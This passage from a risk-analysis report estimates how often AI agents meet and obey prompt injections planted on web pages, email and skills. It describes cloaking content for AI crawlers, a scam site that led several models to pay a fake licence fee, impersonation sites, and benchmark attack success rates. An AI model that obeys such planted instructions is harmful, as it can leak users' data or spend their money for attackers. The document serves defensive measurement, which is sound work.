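Cloaking means serving one version of a page to AI agents and another to people or crawlers. *A Whole New World* (2025), which proposes such an attack, describes the usual ways a server recognises a visitor. The server can read the user agent (the name a program gives when it requests a page), check whether the visitor's IP address belongs to a data centre or a security company, and test whether the visitor runs JavaScript. Researchers at the security firm SPLX built sites that recognised AI crawlers and sent them altered content, and they named ChatGPT,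 Perplexity and Claude among the possible targets.

Selecting visitors by name does not reach every agent. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique marker texts on test sites to work out which visiting programs supplied which chatbots. Some chatbots' fetchers used a declared name, while others used a generic one. Material reached Claude through the search engine Brave's crawler, and Copilot through Bing's. A site that sent hostile text only to visitors calling themselves Claude would have missed the Brave route. However, a site that sent it only to Bing's crawler might reach Copilot's users without ordinary visitors or other companies' scanners seeing it.

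SPLX's tests and the proposed attack show that cloaking is feasible, but no one appears to have published the share of sites that do it to AI agents. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the affected pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions in page elements were gone. Either the owners had removed them or the sites were hiding them from automated browsers. The researchers checked the pages by hand in an ordinary browser window and classed the 1,583 as removed. That check could not catch a site that had sent Common Crawl a clean page in the first place, a limitation they acknowledge.

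An operator could request each page twice, once as its agent and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the copies. Most differences would not come from attacks. In Zhang's test, the downloader got no usable copy of 11.4% of the pages whose main content the browser received, and the browser failed on 6.5% of the pages the downloader read. The operator should therefore use the comparison only to choose which of the agent's copies to search further for instructions.

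Cloaking probably biases some rates much more than others, because a thief who wants an attack to last has reason to hide it from a crawler, while someone protesting against AI companies has little. The crawl's figure for data theft and damaging commands, at most 0.13 per million pages, is therefore the least reliable. Logging the exact text that the agent received avoids this bias because the log includes content that the site hides from crawlers.

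### Estimating what two searches both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If three-quarters of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably included about three-quarters of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many planted instructions two searches both missed.

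Suppose an operator searches a year of its agents' inputs with a phrase list and confirms 60 planted instructions. A language model then reads the same inputs, without access to the first results, and finds 40 that reviewers confirm. Both searches found the same 30 instructions. The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, 60 × 40 / 30, or 80. The searches found 70 different instructions, so about 10 were in neither set of results. With counts this small, the total is uncertain by about 10 in either direction. The phrase list found 30 of the model's 40, so its estimated sensitivity is 75%, which can be used in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

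The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, so an instruction found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. Searches for hostile text often break this assumption because both easily find crude attacks. Suppose there are 100 instructions, half crude and half subtle, and each search finds 80% of the crude ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each search finds 50 instructions, with 34 in common on average. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74, when the true total is 100.

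Data from the study by Khodayari and colleagues allow a rough estimate. The study found 285 affected hosts in Common Crawl, 1,700 in Censys and 155 in Shodan. These add up to 2,140, but only 2,042 hosts were distinct, so Common Crawl and Censys can have shared at most 98. The formula therefore gives at least 285 × 1,700 / 98, or about 4,900 affected hosts, more than twice the number found. As trackr.live points out, the study does not report how the overlap is split among the sources. If Common Crawl and Censys shared only 20 hosts, the estimate would be about 24,000.

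Neither figure deserves much weight. Common Crawl mostly follows links while Censys scans IP addresses, so a host that is easy for one to find may be hard for the other. This makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. All three sources also relied on the same phrase list, so hosts with other wording could not appear in any of them, which lowers the estimate. For a usable estimate, the second search should cover the same pages by a different method. If both searches use the same archive, they would still miss cloaked text and pages behind logins.

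### Weighting by what agents visit

The rate of 8.1 per million weights every page equally, whether thousands of agents open it each day or none do. Khodayari and colleagues compared the affected domains with Tranco, a ranking of domains by popularity. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000, with the highest rates between there and rank one million.

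To apply this, an operator looks up the rank of each host in its log, calculates the share of page views in each band, multiplies each share by the band's rate, and adds the results. The study shows the rates for each band only in charts, so the numbers below are invented to match the published pattern and the overall rate of 8.1.

| Popularity rank | Affected pages per million | Share of crawled pages | Share of an office agent's page views | Share of a specialist research agent's page views |
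|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10,000 | 1 | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 4 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 100,001–1 million | 20 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Lower or unranked | 6 | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| **Weighted rate per million** | | 8.1 | 4.0 | 10.2 |

On these numbers, the office agent encounters planted instructions at half the crawl's rate, and the research agent at 1.25 times the crawl's rate. The rate depends on a site's subject as well as its popularity. Khodayari and colleagues found raised rates for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services, even on some highly ranked domains, and comparatively low rates for banking and air travel. An agent that screens job adverts would therefore need its own weights.

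The measured rate on popular sites could be low partly because crawlers fail to read some of their pages. In Zhang's test, 26.3% of successful downloads from the 10,000 most popular domains lacked the main content, compared with 16.4% for ranks 100,001 to one million. Correcting for this would raise the top band's rate by about 13% relative to the lower band's, too little to explain a sharp rise between the two. The crawl's lack of social media is a more serious problem because Reddit, YouTube and Facebook are among the most popular sites. An operator should leave these platforms out of the top band and estimate their rate separately.

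### Hosts, pages and the effective sample

If the 9,676 affected pages were independent cases, chance alone would give the crawl's rate a 95% range of roughly 7.9 to 8.2 per million, or about 2% either way. The real range is wider because the pages belong to only 285 hosts.

The effective number of cases is the square of the total number of pages divided by the sum of the squares of the hosts' page counts. It would be 285 if all 285 hosts had the same number of pages, but the hosts are very unequal. Five of the most common texts appeared on 1,463, 548, 540, 458 and 359 pages, the first on two hosts and the others on one each. Almost all of these pages must come from Common Crawl, because Censys and Shodan returned little more than one page per host. If the texts were on six different hosts, the effective number of cases is at most about 45, even with the other pages spread evenly over the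 remaining hosts. The 95% range then widens to about 5.7 to 10.5 per million.

Zhang's data show the same problem. All 36 pages from the publisher MDPI fell into the test set, and 35 of them were unusable. Removing MDPI lowered the share of unusable downloads in the set from 25.7% to 22.7%. Zhang therefore calculated ranges by drawing whole sites at random, with repeats, 2,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. An operator can do the same with the hosts in its own log. Drawing individual pages instead would give a range that is far too narrow.

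Reweighting makes the small number of affected hosts a bigger problem. If only ten of the 285 affected hosts were among the most popular 10,000 domains, the 95% range for that count would be about 5 to 18. The weighted estimate for an office agent that spends most of its time on popular sites would then come mostly from the popularity band with the fewest cases.

### When a search finds nothing

A firm that searches its own logs will often find no planted instructions. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent items contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper limit. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and drug regulators use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial.

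The table gives the clean sample that the office assistant, with its 18,750 web pages a year, would need for various limits.

| Upper limit on hostile pages | Clean pages needed | Working time for one assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.6 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years |
| 8.1 per million, the crawl's rate | 370,000 | 20 years |
| 1 per million | 3 million | 160 years |
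| 0.13 per million, the crawl's limit for theft and damage | 23 million | 1,230 years |

A year's clean log from one assistant therefore cannot improve on the crawl. It limits the rate to 160 per million pages, or three hostile pages a year, and the yearly limit is the same however many pages the assistant reads. But clean logs from a thousand assistants over a year would lower the limit to one hostile page per assistant every 333 years, provided their reading is independent.

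*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says the rule of three is accurate only for samples above about 30, and recommends considering how thorough the search was before relying on a count of zero. If the scanner finds only 60% of planted instructions, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n. Holzbauer and colleagues checked 18 of the flagged skill repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. With a sample that small, up to 15% of similar repositories could still be hostile, according to the exact calculation.

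Clustering also matters when the search finds no hostile pages. If the assistant's 18,750 pages came from only 2,000 hosts, and a hostile owner would put the same text on every page, the effective sample size is closer to 2,000 than to 18,750. The upper limit is then 0.15% of hosts. If visits are spread evenly across hosts, that is 1,500 page views per million, about nine times the limit from counting pages.

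An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/n rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. Likewise, an operator who used 3/n as π would assign a higher risk to an agent with a short log than to an identical agent with a long one. For untargeted web attacks, the crawl's rate, reweighted for the agent's visits, is a better central estimate, and the operator can use a clean log to rule out rates well above it.

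## Estimating how often an encountered instruction is obeyed

Once an operator has estimated how many hostile instructions reach its agent's model, it needs s, the share of those that the agent obeys. Published values range from 0% to 94%, because both the models and the attackers represented in the tests differ. An operator therefore needs a test that represents the attacker it expects.

| Evidence | What the tester does | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
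|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions found on real pages | Shows them to models unchanged | s for untargeted text today | Most are crude, and their authors can improve them |
| Fixed benchmark attacks | Runs one prepared set against every agent | How agents compare on those attacks | Sets no limit on other attacks |
| Adaptive or repeated attacks | Lets an attacker try many times | s for a targeted attacker | Depends on the attacker's skill and number of tries |

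### Real instructions from the web

Khodayari and colleagues tested instructions from their own corpus. They drew 100 distinct texts at random, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the page. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every answer and found that the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising in 81 runs (1.6%).

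| Page format | Obeyed | Runs that failed | Obeyed, leaving out failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Most failures happened because the page was too long, and a model that produces no answer cannot obey an instruction. Excluding the failed runs raises the HTML and raw rates only slightly, so failures explain little of the gap between formats. This correction may be slightly too small, because small models failed most often and also obeyed most often.

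| Models | Runs | Obeyed | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters (3 models) | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| Medium (5) | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| Large (3) | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Closed (2: GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini) | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

The 0.6% for closed models is an average over four formats, and it is too low for an agent that reads plain text. On plain text, small models obeyed in 8.0% of runs and every other class in at least 2.4%. For closed models, that minimum is about five of 200 plain-text runs, which matches their total across all four formats. They therefore obeyed in 2.5% of plain-text runs and in none of the other 600. With only five cases, the 95% range for the 2.5% is about 0.8% to 5.7%. In six runs across all the models, the model warned about the instruction and obeyed it anyway, so a logged warning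 does not mean that an attack failed.

The 3.9% plain-text rate also combines r with s, because it covers all runs, including those where stripping removed the instruction. At most about 30% of the instructions in the whole corpus would survive stripping. If the same share survived in the 100 sampled texts, models obeyed about 13% of the plain-text instructions they received. The mix may differ among distinct texts, so the true s on plain text is somewhere between 3.9% and 13%. An operator who uses the 3.9% should not multiply it by r again.

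These runs tested how models without tools read a page. Most of the texts ask for odd output such as random numbers, which a model may print more readily than it would send someone's files to a stranger. Khodayari and colleagues caution that complete agents could be more or less susceptible.

### A live payment scam

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports a test of whether agents obey a scam site's instruction to pay. Zscaler, a security company, had found a site that posed as documentation for a Python library and told visiting agents to buy a fake $3 licence key. The site's operators had also raised its search ranking. Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it with 26 models in an isolated environment with no real money. Four of the models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

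Four in 26 is 15%, but that is a share of models, not the s of any one agent. Zscaler gives one verdict per model and doesn't report the number of runs, so a model that pays one time in five could have landed in either group. The agent also had no spending limit, because Zscaler wanted to measure the worst case. A limit might not have stopped the payment, though. SC Media quotes Zscaler's Amit Banker, who suspects that the scammers ask for $1–5 partly to stay within agents' usual limits. In that case a limit would reduce L, the loss per success, but not s.

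Nobody has shown that a real agent paid. According to SC Media, the scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. The site also took cards, and card payments would not appear in the wallet.

A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to treat it as the official one. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites they trusted.

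| What the agent had to compare | Models that trusted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The real DeBank site | None |
| Other web sources, but not the real site | GPT-5.4 |
| Nothing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Zscaler reports that two of 26 models were fooled, but each condition fooled at most one. This suggests that s depends on what else the agent reads during a task. An agent that checks a known address before trusting a site should have a lower s against impersonation than one that relies on search results.

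### Fixed benchmark attacks

An agent's s also depends on its harness, the software that shows the model web pages and turns its decisions into clicks and typing. Wu and colleagues ran 158 prompt-injection tasks on six open-source harnesses, each with seven different models. The attack success rate ranged from 8.0% to 49.4% across harnesses but only from 27.8% to 37.6% across models. Two commercial agents had lower rates than most of the open-source harnesses, with 16.7% for Claude Computer Use, running Claude Haiku 4.5, and 14.3% for Gemini Computer Use, running Gemini 3.7 Flash. A rate that a developer measured in its own harness may therefore be far off for the same model in a different one.

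These percentages exclude tasks that the agent was too weak to complete even without an attack, so they are higher than they would be if they counted all tasks. Across every type of attack in the benchmark, the harness Agent-E failed 20.2% of the tests that it could complete without an attack. Those made up only 61.3% of the tests, so it failed about 12% of all tests in this way. The higher figure is safer for planning, because a better model would make the agent more capable but not necessarily more cautious.

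Some of the measured attack success was also not caused by planted instructions. Wu and colleagues included pages with no injected text, and an agent using the SeeAct harness took the unsafe action in 50.0% of those tasks, compared with 49.4% of the tasks with an injection. In one example, an agent filled in a credit-card field in a form for choosing courses. An operator who tests its own agent should also run each task on a clean copy of the page, without the injected text. Harm that also occurs on the clean copy needs its own estimate, because it does not depend on how many hostile instructions the agent meets.

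A very low success rate on a fixed set of attacks can be a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that attacks on Anthropic's coding agent had a 0.00% success rate in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios with ten runs each. One researcher's targeted attack then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of tries. By the rule of three, 720 clean runs would put s below about 0.4%, or below about 4% if only the 72 scenarios count as independent. Both limits apply only to attacks drawn from the same population as those tested.

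### Attackers with many attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, runs public competitions in which people attack AI systems. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, these competitions supply the attacks for its benchmarks, and it keeps the test items private so that developers do not train on them. TechFeed describes an injection benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security. It has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly perfect scores.

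The benchmark measures the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security quotes the results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's description of the model's tests. Gray Swan later published its own results, also within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of them.

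| Model | One attempt | Within 15 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | 2.5% | iAfrica |
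| Kimi K3.1 Pro | | 64.7% | Fakti |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The last four rows may come from a different version of the test, so small differences between the two groups mean little, but a change of version would not explain the difference between 2% and 94%. The two highest rates belong to open-weight models, and iAfrica reports that open-weight models did worse in general. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself. Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, and its own model still had the worst injection result, which is some evidence against favouritism.

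The attempts in this benchmark appear to come from a stock of existing attacks, so they represent an attacker who tries one known attack after another. An attacker who rewrites an attack after each failure could succeed more often.

OpenAI's latest figure is not comparable with these. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for robustness to indirect injection, which implies a failure rate of about 2.9%. This figure and the 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol come from different tests, so the sevenfold difference between them does not measure improvement. The same announcement gives a score of 99.99% for direct injection. An operator who used that score to estimate s for an agent that reads web pages would understate s by a factor of nearly 300.

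### Task type and safeguards

The same model can be safe in one kind of work and easy to attack in another. VentureBeat gives figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI* lists 10.7% for the same model on another benchmark.

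The graphical-interface results probably come from only 14 scenarios or a small multiple of that, since 78.6% is 11 out of 14 and 57.1% is 8 out of 14. With 14 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval around the 57.1% would run from about 29% to 82%. The figures are probably too high for newer models. Anthropic reports that the largest gains in agent safety from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. In the browser test mentioned earlier, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios.

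Safeguards outside the model can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic's 1.4% figure for Opus 4.5 as a browser agent comes from a wider comparison of models and safeguards.

| Model | Model alone | With the earlier safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

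The earlier safeguards barely helped, while the improved ones stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would have worked. The first column is the better starting point for a developer who runs the same model in its own software, which may not have those safeguards. An operator whose r already accounts for a filter needs a value of s measured without that filter, to avoid counting it twice.

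### One attempt and many

If each attempt independently succeeded with probability s, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Measured rates are usually lower. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 at three different attempt counts. The model is now old, but few sources publish results at three attempt counts for the same test.

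| Attempts | Measured | Formula, with s = 4.7% | If 37% of cases never give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is nearly right at ten attempts and badly wrong at a hundred. The last column assumes that attacks can succeed in only 63% of the test cases, with a 7.5% chance per attempt in those cases. The average chance for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the chance of success within k attempts becomes 0.63 × (1 − 0.925ᵏ), which fits the measurements closely. Attacks succeed early in the easy cases, so most later attempts are made on cases where that kind of attack does not work. The close fit does not prove that the other 37% are safe, since a thousand attempts or a better attacker might break some of them.

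The same applies to an agent on the web that repeatedly encounters copies of the same text. A model that ignores a request for random numbers on one page will probably ignore it on the next thousand. This correlation changes the chance of at least one success, but not the expected number of successes, which depends only on the average s.

The formula can also underestimate the success rate when an attacker learns from each refusal, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones. In *BrowseSafe++*, revising the attacks up to 64 times raised the success rate against GPT-5.5 from 0.49% to 65.23%, while 64 independent attempts would have given 27%.

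It is therefore safer to take the many-attempt rate from a test than to calculate it from the single-attempt rate, and an operator should check which of the two a developer has published. Anthropic's 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is the share of all attacks that succeeded, although it looks like the chance of at least one success within 100 attempts. With an average of 1.4 successes per 100 attempts, the share of environments that the attacker broke at least once could be as low as 1.4%, if every attempt worked in those environments and none worked elsewhere, or as high as 100%, if one or two attempts worked in every environment. If attempts were independent, it would be 76%.

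### Choosing s

For untargeted attacks, the rates for real web instructions are the best starting point, because they are based on what strangers are planting now. For a targeted attack, the operator should use the rate for an attacker with many attempts.

| Agent and threat | Starting value for s | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model reading plain text, untargeted | 2.5% (0.8–5.7%), with r partly included | 5 of 200 runs |
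| Closed model reading HTML or snapshots, untargeted | Under about 1% | None of 400 runs |
| Small open model reading plain text, untargeted | 8% | Khodayari and colleagues |
| Agent that can pay, on a scam page | Test the model in use | 4 of 26 models paid |
| Among the most robust closed models, targeted | At least 2–3% | 15 attempts from a stock of attacks |
| Weak open-weight model, targeted | 65–94% | The same kind of test |
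| Agent that operates a graphical interface, targeted | About 57% | Opus 4.6 with safeguards, 200 attempts |

The untargeted values would be too low for an agent with payment tools if scams like the one Zscaler found became common. That scam's fake licence fee looked like a normal step in the agent's task, whereas most of the texts in the crawl openly tell a model to drop its task. The operator can also measure s with the texts that Khodayari and colleagues published. Running each of the 54 most common templates 20 times through its agent takes 1,080 runs. The operator should then weight each template's result by the number of copies found, since an agent is much more likely to encounter the common ones.

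A targeted value is the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, so the operator should not multiply it by the number of messages the attacker sends. The right number of attempts to assume depends on who can use the agent. Attackers can rehearse on a popular product and send the victim only an attack that works, so a test with 100 or 200 attempts is a fair guide. An attacker targeting a firm's internal assistant usually has to send each attempt to the firm and may never learn why it failed. In that case, the operator could use the success rate after as many attempts as the assistant would read before someone noticed the attack.

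Any of these values can change as soon as the operator switches models. By the figures on Gray Swan's tracker, replacing Gemini 4 Argon with Kimi K3.1 Pro would raise the chance of a break within 15 attempts from 2.3% to 64.7%, even if the agent read the same pages and mail.

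## Combining exposure, success and harm into one figure

Each item that an agent reads has a chance of π × r × s of hijacking it. Adding that chance over all the items in a channel, and then over all the channels, gives λ (lambda), the number of successful attacks to expect in a year:

λ = sum over channels of (N × π × r × s)

The expected loss is λ × L, and the chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − e^(−λ). The second formula holds because the chance that every item in a channel fails, (1 − π × r × s)ᴺ, is almost exactly e^(−λ) when each item's chance of success is tiny. The chance of at least one success is about 1% when λ is 0.01 and 95% when λ is 3.

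The operator should multiply within each channel, then add the results across channels. Suppose 90% of an agent's items come from a channel where one item per million is hostile and the agent obeys 0.1% of the hostile items. The other 10% come from a channel where 100 items per million are hostile and the agent obeys 10% of them. Multiplying the average π by the average s would make λ about eight times too low, because most of the hostile text is in the channel where the agent is easiest to fool.

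The formulas also rest on four assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Successes are independent | Many items carry the same text, which works on all of them or none | λ is still right, but 1 − e^(−λ) is too high |
| Attackers don't care which items the agent reads | Attackers plant text on pages that agents open often | λ is too low |
| π and s describe the same instructions | π counts attempts at theft, but s comes from tests with pranks | λ could be too high or too low |
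| Every success costs L on average | The operator switches the agent off after the first success | λ × L is too high |

If λ is 0.5 and successes are independent, an agent has a 39% chance of at least one success in the year. If successes come in batches of ten, the chance falls to 5%, although the expected number is the same. For an operator who would retire the agent after one success, the expected loss with independent successes is (1 − e^(−λ)) × L, or 0.39 × L here.

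Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), an established method for expressing cyber risk in money, has the same structure. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) describes how FAIR combines threat event frequency and susceptibility into loss event frequency, then combines that frequency with monetary impact to give risk. For prompt injection, the threat event frequency is N × π × r, the susceptibility is s, and the loss event frequency is λ. A firm that already uses FAIR can therefore compare its estimates for agents with those for its other cyber risks.

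### A browsing agent and data theft

Suppose an agent opens 200 web pages a day, or 73,000 a year, and its operator worries about data theft. The rates below come from the web crawl and the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues.

| Step | Calculation | Result per agent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions on the pages it opens | 73,000 × 8 per million | 0.58 |
| Those that seek data theft | × 13 / 15,387 | 0.00049 |
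| Those that reach the model | × 1 | 0.00049 |
| Those that a closed model obeys | × 0.6% | 0.000003 |

This gives about three successful thefts a year per million agents. An operator with 1,000 such agents would expect one about every 340 years.

The calculation sets r to 1 because the 0.6% already accounts for instructions that the page format removed. The share of 13 in 15,387 comes from the combined corpus, not from Common Crawl alone. If all 13 came from Common Crawl, the share would be 13 in 12,075 and the result 3.8 per million agents. If none did, the crawl would provide no evidence of theft. Nine of the 13 target only the system prompt, so the rate for passwords, keys and other secrets is about 0.9 per million agents.

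The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Successes per million agents per year |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| The crawl search missed nine in ten planted instructions | 30 |
| The agent uses a small open model, which obeys 4.2% | 21 |
| The operator also counts damaging commands, such as deleting files | 39 |
| The agent also has ten marketplace skills, of which 0.16% are hostile | 99 |

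Changes to factors in the same channel multiply, so a tenfold undercount and a small model together give about 210 per million. The skills are a separate channel, so their contribution adds to the original three.

The ten skills add more to the estimate than the 73,000 pages. At the confirmed rate for two registries in January 2026, an agent with ten randomly chosen skills would have 0.016 hostile ones on average, about 32 times the number of theft instructions it would encounter on the web in a year. The figure of 99 assumes that the agent loads each skill once and obeys 0.6% of the hostile ones, but agents probably obey skills far more often. If the agent obeyed half of the hostile skills, the skills alone would cause 8,000 successes per million agents.

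### Adding an inbox and a targeted attacker

Suppose the same agent also handles a user's email. The middle estimate for untargeted mail was 0.0008 emails with hostile instructions per inbox per year, and closed models followed 2.5% of the instructions in the plain-text test. That adds 20 successes per million agents per year.

For a targeted attacker, the term is a times the success rate of a whole campaign, where a is the chance that someone tries to hijack this agent during the year. Suppose a is 1% and the campaign succeeds 2% of the time, the rate for Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts.

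| Source of attack | Encounters or campaigns per agent per year | Success rate | Successes per million agents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, untargeted data theft | 0.00049 | 0.6% | 3 |
| Email, untargeted | 0.0008 | 2.5% | 20 |
| Targeted campaign | 0.01 | 2% | 200 |
| **Total** | | | **223** |

The targeted attacker accounts for 90% of the total. Doubling the web rate would raise the total by about 1%, so the operator of such an agent has little reason to refine the crawl figure. The success rates come from tests of different models, so the table indicates the relative size of the terms but doesn't forecast results for any product.

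The 1% is a guess, and no published data would give the true value, but the operator can work out how large *a* must be for the targeted term to exceed the other two combined. At a 2% success rate, the threshold is about one in 870 per year. A law firm handling a hostile takeover would probably be well above that, while the owner of a personal assistant with nothing worth stealing might be far below it. With a model against which attacks succeed 64.7% of the time within 15 attempts, the threshold falls to about one in 28,000.

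If a firm's attackers want something that any of its agents could provide, the firm should estimate *a* once for the whole organisation, because having 1,000 assistants does not make it 1,000 times as likely to be targeted as having one. But each extra assistant may give the attacker another way in, so the campaign's success rate can rise with the number of agents.

### What one success costs

A stolen system prompt and a stolen password file each count as one success in λ, so the operator should calculate λ × L separately for each type of action and add the results. L depends on what the agent's tools allow and on whether anyone can undo the action.

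*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores actions by how hard they are to reverse. The score multiplies the other risk factors, so an action with a score of zero produces no loss.

| Action | Irreversibility score |
|---|---|
| Read a file or run a search | 0.00 |
| Edit a file under version control | 0.10 |
| Delete something that has a backup | 0.70 |
| Send an email or other outside message | 0.80 |
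| Complete a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Permanently delete data | 1.00 |

The next step is to assign a dollar value to what the agent can affect. The average is $2,000 for a customer whose agent mainly reads, $12,000 for customer support, $35,000 for a software company's coding agent and $250,000 for financial operations. The same payment instruction could therefore cost one customer over a hundred times as much as another. These values are assumptions based on public incidents, because there is no record yet of settled insurance claims for AI agents. Two experts checked a sample of 300 resulting labels and left 295 unchanged, which shows that the labels seemed reasonable to them but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

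Scoring reads as zero can understate the harm from prompt injection. An agent that fetches a web address chosen by an attacker can send stolen data inside the address, although a log would show only a read. An operator should therefore score any request to an outside server as an outside message.

A common way to estimate the harm from a data leak is to multiply the number of records by a cost per record. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* uses the example of an agent with access to 500,000 personal records, which at $150 each gives a loss of $75 million. This estimate assumes that one successful attack leaks the whole database. If the agent's tools return at most 20 records per request and the agent leaks only one result, the same method gives $3,000. The limit on what an agent can retrieve or send can matter more than the size of the database.

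The operator can also remove a type of loss altogether. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in a session without human approval: processing untrusted text, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally. An agent that reads web pages and private files but cannot send anything out has little means of leaking the files, even if it obeys a planted instruction.

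### Published loss figures

*Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, by Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), gives the most detailed published loss estimate for prompt injection. They built a question-answering service on a small DeepSeek model, gave it 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers, and attacked it with an automated tool. All 160 attacks that placed instructions in retrieved text succeeded, as did all 500 direct prompt injections. They then simulated 10,000 attacks of each kind and drew a loss for each success from a range based on IBM's 2024 data breach report.

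| | Lowest loss | Most likely loss | Highest loss | Expected loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved text | $1,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $73,310 |
| Direct prompt injection | $1,000 | $10,000 | $150,000 | $53,718 |

The expected losses depend almost entirely on the assumed ranges. The mean of the range for retrieved text is ($1,000 + $20,000 + $200,000) / 3, or about $73,700, and multiplying it by a success rate near 100% hardly changes it. The figures also assume that an attack takes place. If every theft from the browsing agent cost $73,700, its expected loss from web pages would be about 22 cents a year. Excluding thefts of the system prompt, which usually cost little, would reduce that to 7 cents.

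This difference affects which defences are worth buying. In the same study, blocking access to the sensitive records cut the expected loss from instructions in retrieved text by about $64,500 per attack, at an assumed cost of $30,000 a year. The control would pay for itself if the service faced one such attack about every two years. An agent that encounters 0.00049 theft instructions a year faces one about every 2,000 years, so about 940 agents would have to share the cost, even if their model obeyed every instruction.

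The FAIR Institute estimates an annual loss of $6 million to $12 million for an agent that checks suppliers' security and emails them about problems. The agent scans 500 suppliers a day, and 0.5% of scans lead to a harmful email, each costing $50,000 to $250,000. The Institute counts this as 2.5 harmful emails a week, but 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 a day. If the agent scans every day, the annual loss from these inputs would be $46 million to $228 million.

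The 0.5% deserves more scrutiny than the arithmetic because the Institute assumed it and combined the model's own mistakes with successful injections. If each scan opens one web page, the crawl's rates imply that the agent would encounter 1.5 planted instructions a year and obey one about every 114 years. Injection would then cost at most about $2,200 a year, and the $80,000 of controls that the Institute recommends would be worth the money only if they prevented other errors. The crawl's rate may be too low for this agent, though, because a supplier has a motive to plant text that improves its own rating.

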